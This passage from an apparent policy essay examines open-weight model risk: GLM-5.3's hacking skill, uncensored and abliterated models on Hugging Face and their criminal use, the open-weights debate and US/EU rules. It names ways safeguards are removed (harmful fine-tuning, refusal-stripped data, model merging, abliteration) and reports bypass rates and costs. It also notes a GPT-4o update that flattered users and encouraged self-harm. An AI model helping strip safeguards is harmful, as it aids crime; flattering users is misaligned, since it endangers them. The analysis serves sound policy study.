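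Wallace and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. If every developer may exceed the best existing open model by a small margin δ, then after *n* releases the best open model's capability *c*<sub>n</sub> can reach

$$c_n = c_0 + n\,\delta$$

Suppose open models score 50 on a test where 60 is dangerous and a 2-point gain counts as small. Five successive releases that each add 2 points will reach the dangerous level, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

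### A more capable open model a year later

In 2025 Wallace and colleagues found that every model they had tested was well below "High" for hacking. Open models have since become much better at it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company also published the model's scores on two benchmarks of hacking skill. Those scores don't measure how much more dangerous an attacker could make the model, which was the question OpenAI had asked.

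After GLM-5.3 was released, Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises them. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Each rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. On a second set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, never succeeded.

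Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. But Fasano and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

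This release was a much larger step in added harm than gpt-oss. The retrained gpt-oss was close to existing open models on most tests, whereas GLM-5.3 could do things its predecessor, GLM-5.2, could not do at all. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

Such an advantage lasts until other open models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. A developer that holds back its weights may therefore delay public access to a skill by only a few months, though defenders can use that time to fix flaws.

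### Modified models in circulation

People remove refusals from many open models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had found 8,608 repositories a year earlier, but its search also included broader terms such as "roleplay". The 20 modified models tested in that study complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Small modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

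Some of these models are very popular. Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* reports 552,026 downloads for one of them. A June 2026 Hugging Face listing appears to show 2.77 million downloads for another. For comparison, Casper and colleagues put downloads of the original gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month in 2025. These figures overstate the number of users, because a rented computer may download the same model again each time it starts.

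#### Fine-tuning and other methods

The totals include uncensored models made by methods other than harmful fine-tuning. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of making an uncensored model. Some people fine-tune a model on harmful answers, or on ordinary data with every refusal deleted. Others merge it with a model that is already uncensored. A newer method is abliteration, the popular name for the direct weight edit by Arditi and colleagues. The model with 552,026 downloads was made by abliteration, so a defence that blocked only fine-tuning would not have prevented it.

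Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing which models and datasets each one came from. They checked a random sample of 84 and found no mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about 4%. But their definition includes models that never had refusals. The most downloaded, at over 19 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that had no refusals to remove. The totals are therefore better evidence of how easily people can get a model that doesn't refuse than of how often someone has retrained a model to remove its refusals.

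#### Use in crime

Lin and colleagues also looked for services built on these models and found 52 web applications, 229 open-source programs, and 32 listings on three underground forums. The uses included malicious code, help with hacking, and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. Experienced forum members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

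This is good evidence that criminals use modified models, but it doesn't show how much additional crime the models cause. Some of these users could have managed with a jailbreak or ordinary hacking tools. The study also did not look for rarer and more serious crimes, such as making biological weapons.

Taking models down has had limited effect. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks but left up other modified models by the same person. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified had already spread to other platforms.

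### The dispute over open weights

Opponents of releasing very capable weights argue mainly that nobody can undo the release. Casper and colleagues compare gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way. GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a start-up launched a version without refusals on 31 August, only days after Z.ai's two-week delay had ended. The start-up markets it for offensive hacking and security testing.

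Supporters of open models point to benefits that closed models can't fully match. AISI notes that organisations can run open models privately, without sending data to a provider, and can adapt them to their own work. No provider can change or retire the open model an organisation depends on, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning customers are about to lose the service. Open models can also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it was compared to. Researchers also need the weights for much of their safety work, including most experiments on harmful fine-tuning and nearly all independent tests of defences. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that open models stop a few companies from controlling the technology.

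Both sides claim that their approach helps defenders. Fasano and colleagues accept that people can use GLM-5.3 to secure their own systems. They also report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, so defenders can benefit from a powerful model without public weights. But Anthropic then decides which defenders get access, and it may not include a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software.

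There is little public evidence of disaster so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers the case for banning open models weaker because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is a fair reply to predictions of immediate catastrophe, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer. Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

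The argument for openness is strongest for models that add little to what people can already download, as most do. For a model well ahead of other open ones in a dangerous skill, a staged release is a reasonable compromise. The developer gives researchers and defenders access first, then publishes the weights once similar skills are available elsewhere or defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai's two weeks were a step in this direction but gave defenders very little time.

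### What the rules ask

US rules require very little of developers who release weights. A report by 商傳媒 describes a voluntary federal framework from August 2026, under which leading developers check new models for safety before release. The framework did not cover open-source models, and as of early September no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act places duties such as technical documentation on the provider of a general-purpose model. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

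Harmful fine-tuning falls below that threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so a third of that is 700,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The guidelines count arithmetic operations, so GPU-hours are only an approximation. An attack that costs $200 uses about 100 GPU-hours, or one seven-thousandth of the threshold, and abliteration involves no training. Even the attacker in OpenAI's study could stay below the threshold, because $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours.

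The threshold reasonably spares small businesses the paperwork required of a model developer, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. The tutoring company would not become a provider under this test, no matter how badly its fine-tuning had damaged the chatbot's refusals. Someone who published a version of gpt-oss without refusals would not become one either.
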